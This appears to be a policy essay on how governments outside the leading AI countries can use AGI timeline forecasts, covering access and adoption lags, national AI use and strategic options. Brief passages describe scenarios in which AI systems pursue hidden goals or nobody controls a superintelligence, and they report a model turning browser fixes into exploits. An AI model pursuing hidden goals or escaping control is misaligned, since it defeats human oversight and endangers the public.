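A government that wants such forecasts may no longer need a large human panel. In July 2026, several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters on ForecastBench, a continuing contest on general questions, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Half the questions are generated from economic and other data series, which suit a machine that can look up and process many figures. The other half come from forecasting platforms and prediction markets, and often require judgement about one-off events. On that half, a system from Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median for the first time.

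The institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and relied on a statistical extrapolation for the comparison, so it planned a new human round for autumn 2026. Metaculus runs a cleaner test by comparing people and machines on the same current questions. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* (2026) reports that the gap between the professionals and the bots in its January to April 2026 contest was so small that it could be noise, whereas the professionals had won easily a year earlier.

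These AI systems were scored on questions that resolve within weeks or months. They have no more feedback than people do on predicting the date of AGI, and they were trained on the same published forecasts, so agreement among them would be weak evidence. A ministry in Nairobi would get more from using them to forecast a hundred questions about Kenya's next twelve months and scoring the answers.

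## How long frontier capabilities take to reach other countries

Nearly every AGI forecast gives a date for the frontier, which usually means an American company. A tax office in Lisbon or Lusaka will feel the effects later, and a planner there can estimate when by adding two delays:

local effect date = frontier date + access lag + adoption lag

The access lag is the time between a capability existing at the frontier and people in the country being able to use it. The adoption lag is the time from then until the capability has a large effect there. Access lags currently last months, while adoption lags probably last years or decades. Some effects of AI reach a country without either delay, so relying on the sum of the two lags is safe for some plans and dangerous for others.

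### Months behind the frontier

A country without frontier AI companies can buy access to frontier models from companies elsewhere or download competing open-weight models. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned, so anyone with enough computing power can run a copy. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese.

Several groups have measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones, which companies keep on their own computers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects comparisons on a general index and on particular skills, and *How far behind are open models* uses 17 benchmarks, some of them private. The Centre for Future Generations gives a figure for the lag of European models, both open and closed.

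| Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|
| Open-weight models, general index, since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Open-weight models, public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| Open-weight models, hacking, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Open-weight models, private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
| European models, behind American and Chinese ones | 6 to 12 months |

The private benchmarks are probably the better guide, since the public ones may be in the models' training data. A model can also look better than it is because its developer chose the tests. The Chinese company MoonshotAI published results on 35 benchmarks when it announced its open-weight model Kimi K3 in July 2026. K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of them (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). That is impressive for an open-weight model five weeks after Fable 5's release, but K3 did not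 beat Fable 5 on most of the tests.

Researchers also measure these lags backwards, by finding how long ago a closed model first reached an open model's score. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used this method in June 2026 and calculated that the open model GLM-5.2 was only 3.4 months behind. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index it used, level with the older GPT-5.4, while Fable 5 already had 60. A government that wants to know when it could download a model as good as Fable 5 needs a forward estimate instead. On Epoch AI's index, open models have been 8 points behind on average this year, and Epoch AI finds that the frontier has gained 14 points a year since September 2024. If open models improve at that rate, they need almost seven months to make up 8 points, not four.

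Even a ten-month lag is short compared with the decades that separate AGI forecasts. But the lag is this short only because a few companies, mostly in China, keep releasing their best models for anyone to download. A ministry in Jakarta could keep using a model it had already downloaded, but if the developers stopped releasing new ones, the access lag might grow from months to years.

### Permission, chips, price and language

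Companies can also delay access to the models they sell. In April 2026 Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview off general sale because it was so good at hacking. It gave the model only to selected organisations, which used it to secure their software through Project Glasswing. On 9 June it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model.

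A Kenyan bank outside the programme therefore waited about two months for access for most work, and longer for anything the safeguards blocked. If open-weight models stay six to seven months behind in hacking, a downloadable equivalent of Mythos Preview would appear around October or November 2026, giving the selected organisations a head start of perhaps half a year.

A future restriction could last longer. A company whose AI does valuable research might earn more by using it than by selling it. OpenAI found its Navier–Stokes proof with a system it had not released. Forecasts of the Automated Coder or of AI that matches top experts include such internal systems, which may go on sale well after the forecast dates.

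Governments can add to the delay by restricting exports. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that would have capped exports of advanced AI chips to most countries. Eighteen allies were exempt, but Poland, Portugal and India were not. The Trump administration scrapped the rule that May, just before companies had to comply. Data-centre planners in Poland therefore faced four months of uncertainty over a limit that never took effect, and they have no guarantee that a similar one won't be imposed.

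A country needs chips to run an AI model even when the model is free. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights take up 2,800 gigabytes of memory at one byte each, far more than an office computer has. Europe has about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity and the United States about 75%, according to the Centre for Future Generations, so American data centres could run about fifteen copies of a model for every one in Europe. This gap hardly matters for a chatbot that Europeans can rent from abroad, but it would matter a great deal if each copy did a worker's job and American customers were bidding for the same chips. Sub-Saharan Africa has 18% of the world's people but 0.6% of its data-centre capacity, according to the World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not*, which is about a thirtieth of the world average per person.

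Smaller models partly get around this. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year or less. A university in Kampala could therefore run something like last year's best model on a good gaming computer, but it would serve only a few people at a time, too few for a whole civil service.

Price is a bigger obstacle for individuals. A $20-a-month chatbot subscription costs $240 a year, more than a fifth of average income even in the richest of the countries the World Bank classifies as low-income. Free versions exist, but agents that can do days of work are expensive everywhere.

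Language used to be a serious barrier in rich countries too. On one exam-style test, GPT-3.5 scored 20 percentage points lower in Japanese than in English. The gap was 9 points for GPT-4o, and more recent models have almost no gap. Speakers of smaller languages have gained less because developers have little text in those languages to train on. The World Bank's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* notes that English accounts for nearly half of the world's web addresses. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* (2025) found lower AI use in countries whose languages are poorly represented online, even after adjusting for income and internet access.

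### Who uses AI in 2026

Microsoft also publishes the broadest comparison of AI use between countries. It estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in a given period, based on data from its own software and adjusted for differences in devices and internet access. The first-quarter figures below are from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), and the second-quarter figures are from two news reports on the next edition, IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026) and InfoQuest's Thai summary (2026).

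| Place | January to March 2026 | April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 70.1% | 73.3% |
| Singapore | 63.4% | 64.3% |
| South Korea | 37.1% | 40.6% |
| United States | 31.3% | 33.0% |
| Global North | 27.5% | 28.8% |
| Japan | 22.5% | 24.7% |
| World | 17.8% | 18.8% |
| Global South | 15.4% | 16.2% |
| Thailand | 12.4% | 13.4% |

The Emirati figure for the second quarter is InfoQuest's. IT之家 repeats the 70.1% from the quarter before.

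The United States builds most frontier models but ranks 21st in using them, so a country doesn't need its own AI industry to have many users. Income matters more, as Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds a strong correlation between AI use and GDP per person, though use in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates is well above what their incomes would predict. Averages for the Global South combine very different countries. For example, AI use in South Africa reached 23.1% in the first quarter, according to IT-Online, nearly twice Thailand's rate.

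Microsoft emphasises that the gap between North and South is widening, from 9.8 percentage points in the first half of 2025 to 12.6 a year later. But the North's usage rate was about 1.8 times the South's at both dates, so use has grown at nearly the same percentage rate in each. The time lag is more useful to planners than the gap in points. The South gained 3.1 points over that year. At that pace, it would reach the North's mid-2025 rate of 22.9% in the second half of 2028, about three years after the North did.

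A three-year lag would be short, but it covers only the first step, having used a chatbot at all, and it is an average that mostly hides the poorest countries. According to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026), nearly 25% of internet users in high-income countries had adopted ChatGPT by April 2025, compared with 5.8% in upper-middle-income countries, 4.7% in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7% in low-income countries. These percentages exclude everyone who is offline.

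Lack of internet access still explains much of the broader gap in AI use. In Microsoft's first-quarter data, 90.1% of people in the North had internet access, compared with 65.7% in the South. If the South had the North's internet access, and the newly connected used AI as often as those already online, its rate of AI use would have been about 21% instead of 15.4%, closing nearly half the gap. The South also trails the North in access to electricity (88.9% versus 98.1%) and basic digital skills (48.2% versus 70.1%). The access figures make places with unreliable service look better off than they are. According to the World Bank, nearly a third of rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa lack reliable electricity, and more than two-thirds lack dependable internet.

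Some tools get round these obstacles. Rori, a tutoring system in Ghana that works by text message on basic phones, produced nearly a year's worth of mathematics learning for as little as $5 a student. Other tools are available but poorly suited to local conditions. One medical AI suggested far too many laboratory tests in Nigeria because it was trained on data from rich countries. A clinic in Lagos that had access to it would have needed local data and corrections from local doctors before relying on it.

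Businesses are also at an early stage of adopting AI. About 23% of formal firms in India and 43% in the United States use it, according to the World Bank, and the gap is larger for advanced uses. The World Bank also found that firms in developing countries mostly use AI to search for information, write and translate. Rich countries aren't far ahead with agents, the kind of AI that would replace whole jobs. Stanford HAI reports that 88% of surveyed organisations used AI in 2025, but in nearly every business function, fewer than 10% used agents.

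### Electric motors and overnight updates

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make the best-known case for slow spread in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that people and institutions change how they work much more slowly than companies invent methods and build products. Electrification took decades because factory owners at first just replaced the steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came after they redesigned the building around many small motors, trained workers differently and reorganised production. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same of AI, especially where mistakes are dangerous and regulators or managers insist on caution. In a survey they cite, 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

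Earlier technologies also offer some evidence that new ones now spread between countries faster. According to the World Bank, lower-income countries began using steam engines widely about 80 years after high-income countries, electricity 40 years after, and computers and the internet 20 years after. ChatGPT got more than 70% of its traffic from the United States at its launch, and within six months middle-income countries accounted for half. These figures are not fully comparable, because the steam figure measures widespread use and the ChatGPT figure counts any visit to the website. Middle-income countries also contain most of the world's people, so half of the traffic still means below-average use per person. Still, the ChatGPT figures show that a free website can reach many users in other countries within months.

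Improvements to an AI service reach other countries even faster than its first version. When OpenAI released GPT-5, which was much better in Korean, people in South Korea could use it without installing anything, and ChatGPT use there surged.

AI may also do some of the work needed to install it. A bank that wants to automate its loans department has to connect the new system to decades-old software, which used to take teams of programmers years. Coding agents can now do part of this work. On GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, Microsoft counted 83,000 agent-written code changes that developers accepted in May 2025 and 2.3 million in March 2026. A more capable system could also write the training manuals and answer employees' questions.

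The two sides disagree most about what holds adoption back. If the main obstacle is a shortage of people to do skilled desk work, such as programming, planning and training, AGI would shorten its own adoption lag by doing that work. AGI would help much less if the main obstacles are law, trust, and the time people take to agree on a new way of working. For example, if an insurer in Milan needed two years to rebuild its software and four to satisfy its regulator, unions and customers, adoption would still take four years even if AGI could do the programming instantly.

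Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is more convincing for today's AI, which people try quickly but use shallowly. It weakens as systems become capable of doing the reorganising that adoption requires. No country has experience with a technology that can manage its own introduction, so planners should allow for much shorter adoption lags than in the past. Low-income countries should expect the lag to shorten less, because software can't build the power lines they may lack.

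### Working out a date for two countries

The figures in this example are illustrative. The frontier range is the Centre for Future Generations' range for AGI, and the lags are rough assumptions. "Large effect" means a visible change in national employment.

| | High-income country | Low-income country |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier date | 2030 to 2040 | 2030 to 2040 |
| Access lag | 0 to 1 year | 1 to 3 years |
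| Adoption lag | 5 to 15 years | 10 to 30 years |
| Adding the ends of the ranges | 2035 to 2056 | 2041 to 2073 |
| Combining the ranges as probabilities | 2038 to 2052 | 2045 to 2068 |

Adding the ends of the ranges makes the result too wide, because it assumes that everything goes quickly or everything goes slowly. The last row is calculated by assuming that each range has an 80% chance of containing the truth and that the errors are symmetrical and unrelated. The combined width is then the square root of the sum of the squared widths, which for the high-income country is √(10² + 1² + 10²), or about 14 years.

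The range runs from 2038 to 2052, centred on mid-2045. For the low-income country, the width is √(10² + 2² + 20²), or just over 22 years, so the range runs from late 2045 to early 2068, centred on the start of 2057.

The access lag barely affects either result. Employment depends far more on how quickly European employers reorganise than on whether Europe's models are six or twelve months behind.

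Errors in forecasting the frontier date and the lag are probably related. Suppose a low-income country will finish connecting its towns to power and the internet in 2042, regardless of when AGI arrives. Offices there would wait at least twelve years for AGI to be much use if it arrives in 2030, but at least two if it arrives in 2040. An earlier frontier date therefore tends to come with a longer lag, and moving the frontier forecast by ten years may move the local date by much less.

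### Effects that cross borders without adoption

The sum does not work at all for cyberattacks, because exposure depends only on how long the capability takes to reach the attacker. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers publish fixes before users receive the update, so an attacker can study a fix to find the flaw. A hospital in Accra that has never used AI is exposed as soon as someone abroad can do this.

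Slow adoption prolongs the hospital's exposure. If attackers can download a capable model seven months after it exists at the frontier, and the hospital gets a defensive tool after two months but needs three more years to use it properly, the hospital is exposed for 31 months, from month 7 to month 38. Project Glasswing tried to give defenders a head start, but that helps the hospital in Accra only if its software suppliers took part and it installs their updates.

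How soon AI affects outsourced jobs depends on the lag in the client's country. A British insurer that automates its customer service can let a contract with a Manila call centre expire, which is often easier than dismissing staff at home. The Philippines may therefore lose jobs before Britain does. The World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) estimates that generative AI puts 4.5% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries at risk of automation, compared with 14.2% in high-income ones. The lower average is reassuring for countries where most people farm or trade, but much less so for a city that depends on call centres. Still, a large fall in demand for outsourcing isn't certain. The World Bank sees growing pressure on the sector, but also finds that the South Asian industries most exposed to AI are attracting more international partnerships.

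Investment can move before a capability reaches the frontier, in which case the lag is negative. Stanford HAI's figures imply that the United States received about 83% of the world's private AI investment in 2025, up from about 73% in 2024, even though investment elsewhere grew by about two-fifths. The expectation of AGI is enough to redirect investment, just as it could raise Kenya's borrowing costs without any breakthrough.

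### Which plans can add the lag

Plans for domestic offices, schools, pensions and hospital staffing can reasonably include both lags, as long as officials keep checking them against local AI use. If Portugal's employment ministry accepts a frontier date of 2032, it doesn't have to expect mass redundancies that year. But Portugal's cyber-defence agency has to use the frontier date or an earlier one, since hacking ability may arrive well before AGI. The Philippine labour ministry needs two dates, one for jobs that serve Filipinos and an earlier one for jobs that serve foreign clients. Finance ministries can't assume a lag before investors change their minds.

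Electricity, internet access and training need different treatment because they partly determine the lag. If Zambia's government postponed rural connections because it expected AI to take twenty years to matter there, the delay would help make that forecast come true, but cyberattacks would still arrive as soon as frontier AI made them possible.

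## How governments and institutes outside the leading countries have used the forecasts

On 20 May 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, used an AI forecast in her speech at the Annual EU Budget Conference 2025. She said that when governments negotiated the current budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050", and that the Commission now expected this "already next year".

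Von der Leyen was arguing for a more flexible budget. The EU commits 90% of its money at the start of each seven-year period, and she said it could redirect less than 4%. She gave AI as her first example of why that was too little, followed by storms and floods. She also said that nobody could know where innovation would lead by the end of the next budget, which is reason enough to keep money in reserve whether AI approaches human reasoning in 2026 or in 2050.

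### Where the Commission got its date

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, used a freedom of information request to find out what the sentence was based on. *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence* (Combs, 2025) reports that the Commission eventually named statements by the chief executives Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of NVIDIA and Sam Altman of OpenAI.

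On 10 November 2025, 73 scientists asked von der Leyen to withdraw the sentence, according to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025). In their letter, quoted in the blog post *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025), they called her claim "unscientific and inaccurate" and dismissed the executives' remarks as marketing. A spokesperson replied that the Commission was not predicting human-level AI for the next year, only saying that progress was "moving faster than older forecasts suggested", according to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*. That position is sensible but weaker than von der Leyen's original claim, which named a year.

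That year is now nearly over, and her claim looks more accurate than it did when the scientists wrote. In November 2026 a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem from 1859, and independent mathematicians verified the proof by computer. The best agent does at least as well as a professional on about two in five paid freelance projects. "Approach human reasoning" is a fair description of such systems, so the letter's word "inaccurate" now seems wrong. But if the signatories took her to mean AI that could do the reasoning in most people's jobs, they were right that 2026 was too early. OpenAI's agents still fail to finish more than half of its two-to-four-hour research tasks without help.

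The complaint about sources is valid regardless of what AI can do now. All three executives sell AI or the chips it runs on, and the Commission could have compared their statements with surveys and forecasting platforms. If it had relied on Amodei alone, it would also have expected AI to write 90% of all code by September 2025.

The contrast between 2050 and 2026 also exaggerates how far opinion had moved. Forecasts from around 2020 with dates near 2050, such as Ajeya Cotra's, were for transformative AI, which is much harder to achieve than AI that "approaches" human reasoning. Von der Leyen could have compared forecasts for the same target by using the Metaculus question on general AI, whose median moved from about 2070 in 2020 to 2030 in early 2025. That roughly 40-year shift would have supported her argument just as well.

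It is harder to show that the forecast changed any spending. Shrishak and Birhane (2025), in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, point out that in its AI Continent plan the Commission also expects the next generation of models to bring a leap towards AGI. They warn about the EU's aim to triple its data-centre capacity within five to seven years, noting that data centres already used 22% of Ireland's electricity in 2024. But Ireland's data centres reached that share before the speech, mostly for reasons unrelated to AGI forecasts. Another of their examples is a generative AI project for the Commission's own staff, costing about €7 million over three years. Whether that project is worthwhile doesn't depend on when AGI arrives.

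### A range for Europe

The Centre for Future Generations and RAND Europe drew on much broader evidence for *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, the 2025 study in which they consider AGI plausible between 2030 and 2040 or earlier. They reviewed about 300 sources, including 80,000 Hours' comparison of five groups of forecasters and a 2023 review by Epoch AI. For that review, Epoch AI combined forecasts of transformative AI and weighted them by its own judgement.

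| Type of forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical models | 8% | 27% | 54% | 2080s |
| Judgements by people and forecasting groups | 25% | 57% | 88% | Mid-2040s |

If the chances rise steadily between 2030 and 2050, the judgements give about a 41% chance of AGI by 2040 and the models about 18%. Only 16 and 10 percentage points of those totals, respectively, fall between 2030 and 2040, so these forecasters did not think AGI would most probably arrive in that range, although a hurried reader could easily assume they did. The review is also from 2023, and forecasters have since moved their dates earlier, which is one reason the European study gives an earlier range than either median.

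The study then examines what might stop AI from getting that far. Developers were running short of text from the internet, but models can also learn from their own attempts at problems. AI data centres could need 68 gigawatts of power worldwide by 2027, slightly more than Poland's generating capacity, though companies were already reopening nuclear plants and renting capacity in the Gulf. Investors might also lose patience. Even so, according to the study, training runs about 1,000 times larger than those of 2025 are likely before 2030. The study found no obstacle that makes AGI soon implausible, but this does not show that AGI soon is likely.

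It mainly recommends that the Commission president order an "AGI Preparedness Report", modelled on Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness, to be finished within months by a team led by someone with political authority. The team would work out which AI capabilities Europe can buy and which it has to control, how to prepare for job losses and new security threats, and what international rules to seek. The study warns that investing too early and failing to secure access could both be very costly. An 18% chance of AGI by 2040 is easily enough to justify a few months of work by a small team, though not enough by itself to justify a giant data centre.

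The study also helps explain why the Commission turned to chief executives. Europe has no leading frontier companies, so its officials often depend on outsiders for technical information. The EU's AI Office has a narrow remit and a fairly small budget, and Germany does not take part in important international forums on AI safety.

### Canada and the next five years

Security officials in Canada have considered much more extreme outcomes. On 26 March 2025, the Privy Council Office, which serves the prime minister and cabinet, and the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank, brought together about 30 officials, researchers and company representatives for a day in Ottawa. Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, describe the five futures for 2030 that the group discussed:

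- AI stalls at about its current level.
- AI becomes very capable but falls short of AGI, and society depends on it in fragile ways.
- Two or more rivals each control a superintelligence.
- One country or company controls the only superintelligence.
- Nobody controls a superintelligence.

Three of the five scenarios include superintelligence by 2030. The organisers chose scenarios that would bring out neglected dangers, and the same method could have produced five without superintelligence. Officials therefore shouldn't treat three out of five as a 60% forecast.

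The workshop's main advice was that governments must prepare for the whole range, including AGI or superintelligence within five years. Cass-Beggs and da Mota cite the pace of progress, the money going into AI and the views of credible scientists, and add that it could happen in as little as one or two years. Their summary came out in 2026, at least nine months after the workshop, which is a long delay if the timeline could be that short.

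AI Governance and Safety Canada, a campaigning non-profit, uses an even shorter timeline. *Preparing for the AI Crisis* (Tessari L'Allié, 2025) says AGI could arrive in one to three years, and bases this partly on what leading companies say. A chart in the paper puts AGI in 2027 and superintelligence in 2029, both with question marks. The paper warned in October 2025 that governments might have less than 18 months (until about April 2027) to put global solutions in place.

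The Canadian government's 2024 budget included 2.4 billion Canadian dollars for AI, largely for computing power and adoption. About 4% of that was for displaced workers and a new AI safety institute. The budget came before the workshop, so it doesn't show that ministers ignored the advice. A later government appointed Canada's first AI minister and set up a task force, but Tessari L'Allié judged in October 2025 that Canada, like other countries, had not yet responded to the possibility of AGI.

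### British scenarios without odds

Britain's government has gone furthest in building AI scenarios into ordinary planning. *AI Scenarios 2030*, published by the Government Office for Science on 15 June 2026, describes five versions of 2030 for all departments to use and deliberately gives no probabilities for them.

| Scenario | What AI can do by 2030 | What happens in Britain and abroad |
|---|---|---|
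| Slow Burn | Beats people at a minority of mental tasks | Little growth and few job losses |
| Open Frontier | The same | Cheap open models spread, and so do attacks |
| Augmented Growth | Matches most people at most mental tasks | A boom in which people still supervise most work |
| Transformation Economy | The same | Many office workers lose their jobs, and most profits go abroad |
| Take-Off | Beats experts at virtually all mental tasks | The United States controls access, and AI systems pursue hidden goals |

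The last three scenarios reach AGI by at least one definition. The document says AGI could also come well after 2030 if it requires a fundamentally new method. It advises officials not to fixate on the term, because it has no agreed definition and AI could transform society before qualifying as AGI.

Leaving out the scenarios' probabilities avoids false precision and stops a department from planning only for the most likely one. It also leaves each department to make the hardest judgement, which is how likely each scenario is. A scenario with a 2% chance looks as important on the page as one with a 40% chance, and a finance ministry can't set aside the same amount for both.

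Scenarios also go out of date. In the two slow scenarios, Slow Burn and Open Frontier, AI in 2030 can do software tasks that take people days but can't produce breakthroughs by itself. By September 2026, less than three months after publication, GPT-6 Astra could do week-long software tasks and another OpenAI system had found the Navier–Stokes proof. Both scenarios still describe AI's unreliability and the obstacles to adoption well, but in mathematics AI has already made the kind of breakthrough they ruled out for 2030.

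One reason may be that the document gives two different rates of progress. It says the length of task AI can complete doubles about every seven months, but also that this length rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. That 180-fold increase is about 7.5 doublings in 23 months, or one about every three months. A department that extended the recent measurements would expect about 2.3 times as many doublings in a given period as one that extended the seven-month figure.

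The Department of Health and Social Care adapted the scenarios so that nobody had to argue about when AGI would arrive. It assumed that highly capable AI would exist and kept only the three scenarios in which it does. Officials then interviewed clinicians, regulators and others about what each scenario would mean for staff, patients and suppliers. However, the department didn't test its plans against a future in which AI is less capable than expected. If a hospital trained fewer radiologists because it expected AI to read the scans, but AI couldn't do so reliably, patients would suffer.

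Britain can also check some claims about current AI for itself. Its AI Security Institute tests frontier models and helped write the scenarios, while the Centre for Future Generations notes that similar capacity in continental Europe is still emerging. Testers can tell a minister whether a company's new model does what the company says, though not when AGI will arrive. Such checks would have been useful to the Commission in 2025.

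Governments that can't afford such a team can use the International AI Safety Report, for which about 30 governments, the EU, the UN and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development nominate experts. The European study recommends the 2025 edition for its account of current AI, and the Government Office for Science cites the 2026 edition for evidence that AI can pass professional exams and outperform specialists on some scientific questions. Both use the report for what AI can already do, which is easier for its experts to agree on than when AGI will arrive.

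### India plans around its shortages

*Evolution of the AI Ecosystem in India*, a chapter in the finance ministry's annual Economic Survey for 2025–26, bases India's AI strategy on the country's constraints in capital, computing capacity, energy and infrastructure. It concludes that pursuing scale for its own sake is neither efficient nor necessary, and recommends separate projects for different industries under a common vision. The Week's *Economic Survey 2025–26* (2026) summarizes the advice as staying out of the race to build frontier models and applying AI to practical economic problems.

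The Survey calls passive consumption, or simply buying whatever foreign companies sell, "the riskiest position of all", according to Outlook Business' *Late Entry An Edge, India Can Chase Inclusive, Resource-Efficient AI Path*. It recommends that India decide what to build at home and what to source abroad. It also says India's existing attempts to build models have some value, because the people involved learn how to do it.

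This reasoning is a more reliable basis for planning than a forecast because officials can measure a shortage of electricity or chips. India would be short of both whether AGI arrived in 2030 or 2060. Wired-Gov's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* gives similar advice to Britain and Canada, arguing that models close to the most advanced are good enough for most uses in factories, hospitals and shipping, provided that organisations actually build them into their work.

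Both arguments assume that countries can keep getting good models from somewhere, and that became less certain in June 2026. ICT Business' *G7 Summit Brought US-EU AI Cooperation into Focus* reports that by 17 June, about a week after Claude Fable 5's release, the American government had ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to that model and the more restricted Mythos 5 on national security grounds. At the G7 summit in Evian, with Amodei in the room, von der Leyen responded that Europe and America use each other's technology and share an interest in safe access to the best models, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU chief says Europe, US need to be strong partners in AI*.

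An Indian company that had built its customer service on Fable 5 would have had to switch to an older or open-weight model, probably several months behind. For most work that is an inconvenience, but it would matter far more if the company relied on the model for half of its work, as it might when AI is close to AGI. India's strategy therefore needs to include a second supplier regardless of when AGI arrives, and this becomes more important as AI improves.

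### Trading for access

Analysts have proposed several strategies for countries without frontier AI companies. Each works better on some timelines than on others, though none depends on AGI arriving in one exact year.

| Strategy | When it works best | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Host data centres in return for access | AGI within about ten years | Washington overrides the deal |
| Specialise in one part of the supply chain | AGI in the mid-2030s or later, unless the country already has a speciality | The speciality stops mattering |
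| Build a frontier model with allies | AGI after about 2030 | Cost and American retaliation |
| Use several suppliers and adopt widely | Late AGI, or any date if access continues | All the best suppliers restrict access |
| Negotiate international limits | AGI late enough to leave time for talks | The leading countries refuse |

The middle column is inferred from how long each strategy takes, since most of its advocates don't give a date.

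Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment favours the first strategy. A country would quickly build data centres and offer the computing power to American AI companies. In return, the companies would have to sell in that country any model they sell in the United States. Leicht expects the best open-weight models to fall further behind, because frontier companies can use their own AI to build the next model and will show less of it to outsiders. Access to American models would then become more valuable every year. But if open models stay a few months behind, as they are now, the host country will have spent a lot on data centres for a small advantage.

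The American government can cancel the access. To reduce this risk, Leicht suggests signing contracts with companies instead of with Washington, because a company that depends on data centres in a country such as Norway will lobby to exempt that country from any ban. The June order casts doubt on this plan, since Anthropic had to comply even though it had many foreign customers to lose. But a company can replace lost customers more easily than lost computing power, so it might lobby harder for a country that hosts its data centres than for one that only buys its services.

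The United Arab Emirates has gone further than most countries in giving up hopes of full technological independence for privileged access to American AI. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) describes it as the first international partner in Stargate, an American-led data-centre project. The Emirates had money and energy to offer. Much of Europe would bargain from a weaker position because its electricity costs far more than America's.

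### Owning a bottleneck

Chatham House takes no position on when AGI will arrive and sets out four paths: specialise, align with one of the two leading countries, share resources with others, or hedge between suppliers. The best example of specialisation is ASML, the Dutch company that alone makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips. The think tank advises governments to look for one or two such niches, invest heavily in them, and give themselves the power to block foreign takeovers. It regards Google's purchase of the British company DeepMind in 2014, for more than $500 million, as a major strategic loss.

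Specialising takes a long time; the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC, for example, has been operating since 1987. A country that started a new speciality in 2027 would probably be too late if AGI arrived in 2030, and nobody knows which products will be as important in the 2030s as chips are now. The Netherlands already has a speciality in chipmaking machines, which ASML produces. But the Centre for Future Generations expects this to give Europe limited leverage in practice, because threatening to withhold the machines would damage relations with allies.

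Leicht is more hopeful about factories and laboratories. Even if an AI designs a cancer drug, somebody still has to run the trials and manufacture the medicine, and Europe, Japan and South Korea are good at this work. On this view, abundant intelligence makes the remaining physical steps more valuable. The opportunity could be brief, though, because the United States would have a strong incentive to build the same factories at home.

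Chatham House considers Japan and Singapore better suited to hedging. Japan rents American computing power and frontier models but also pays for Japanese-language models for its public services. Hedging works on almost any timeline, and it would have reduced the effect of the June order. But it requires skilled staff who can make competing systems work together, which a small ministry may not have.

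Smaller or poorer countries could pool their demand instead. For example, the members of the African Union could negotiate one contract for access to several models, with a clause requiring suppliers to give months of notice before withdrawing. A single ministry in Lusaka would be unlikely to get such a clause. The members would find it hard to agree, though, and Chatham House thinks small groups, such as the Nordic or Gulf states, may coordinate more easily than a large and varied bloc.

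### Building one's own

Leicht estimates that a group of allies, ideally the EU, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Australia and New Zealand, could build a competitive frontier model for about $500 billion over four years. Every six months of delay would add about $100 billion. If the allies started in January 2027, they would finish at the end of 2030. Waiting until January 2029 to see whether AGI was close would raise the cost to about $900 billion and delay completion to the end of 2032.

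Under this strategy, waiting for better evidence therefore has a downside, but acting early is also risky. If an American company reaches AGI in 2028, the allies' model will arrive two years too late to prevent dependence. If AGI is still decades away in 2031, they will have spent $500 billion on a model that they will have to replace at great expense within a year or two.

The project also needs about three million advanced American chips, and probably American coding agents to get started, so the United States could stop it. Leicht suggests that the allies could respond by threatening to withhold ASML's machines or South Korean memory chips. Leicht also argues that the model need not earn back its cost, since governments buy warplanes without expecting a profit, but doubts that the project will happen.

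The Centre for Future Generations' *AI preparedness* proposes a related institution, a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory. Several governments would run it together, train their own models there and do safety research. The safety research would keep some of its value even if the models never caught up with the leading ones, so the project would depend less on when AGI arrives than a project that only tried to match them.

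### Asking for limits

The two Canadian papers place more emphasis on international agreement. Cass-Beggs and da Mota report a recommendation that nobody should develop AGI or superintelligence until a legitimate process has found the risk tolerable. Tessari L'Allié wants Canada to lead the search for a global deal, because Canada is trusted abroad and unlikely to build AGI first.

Canada can't stop an American or Chinese company, and Leicht thinks it would be nearly impossible to persuade the United States to accept a general slowdown. The American economy is heavily invested in AGI, so a pause would harm it more than it would harm China, which could use the time to catch up in chip making. Leicht prefers a narrower ban on AI systems that improve themselves without human involvement. The Canadian reply is that the United States and China could both lose control of an AGI and face mass unemployment,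 so their interests may change quickly. Other governments could write the definitions, inspection methods and draft treaty now, and the leading countries could join later.

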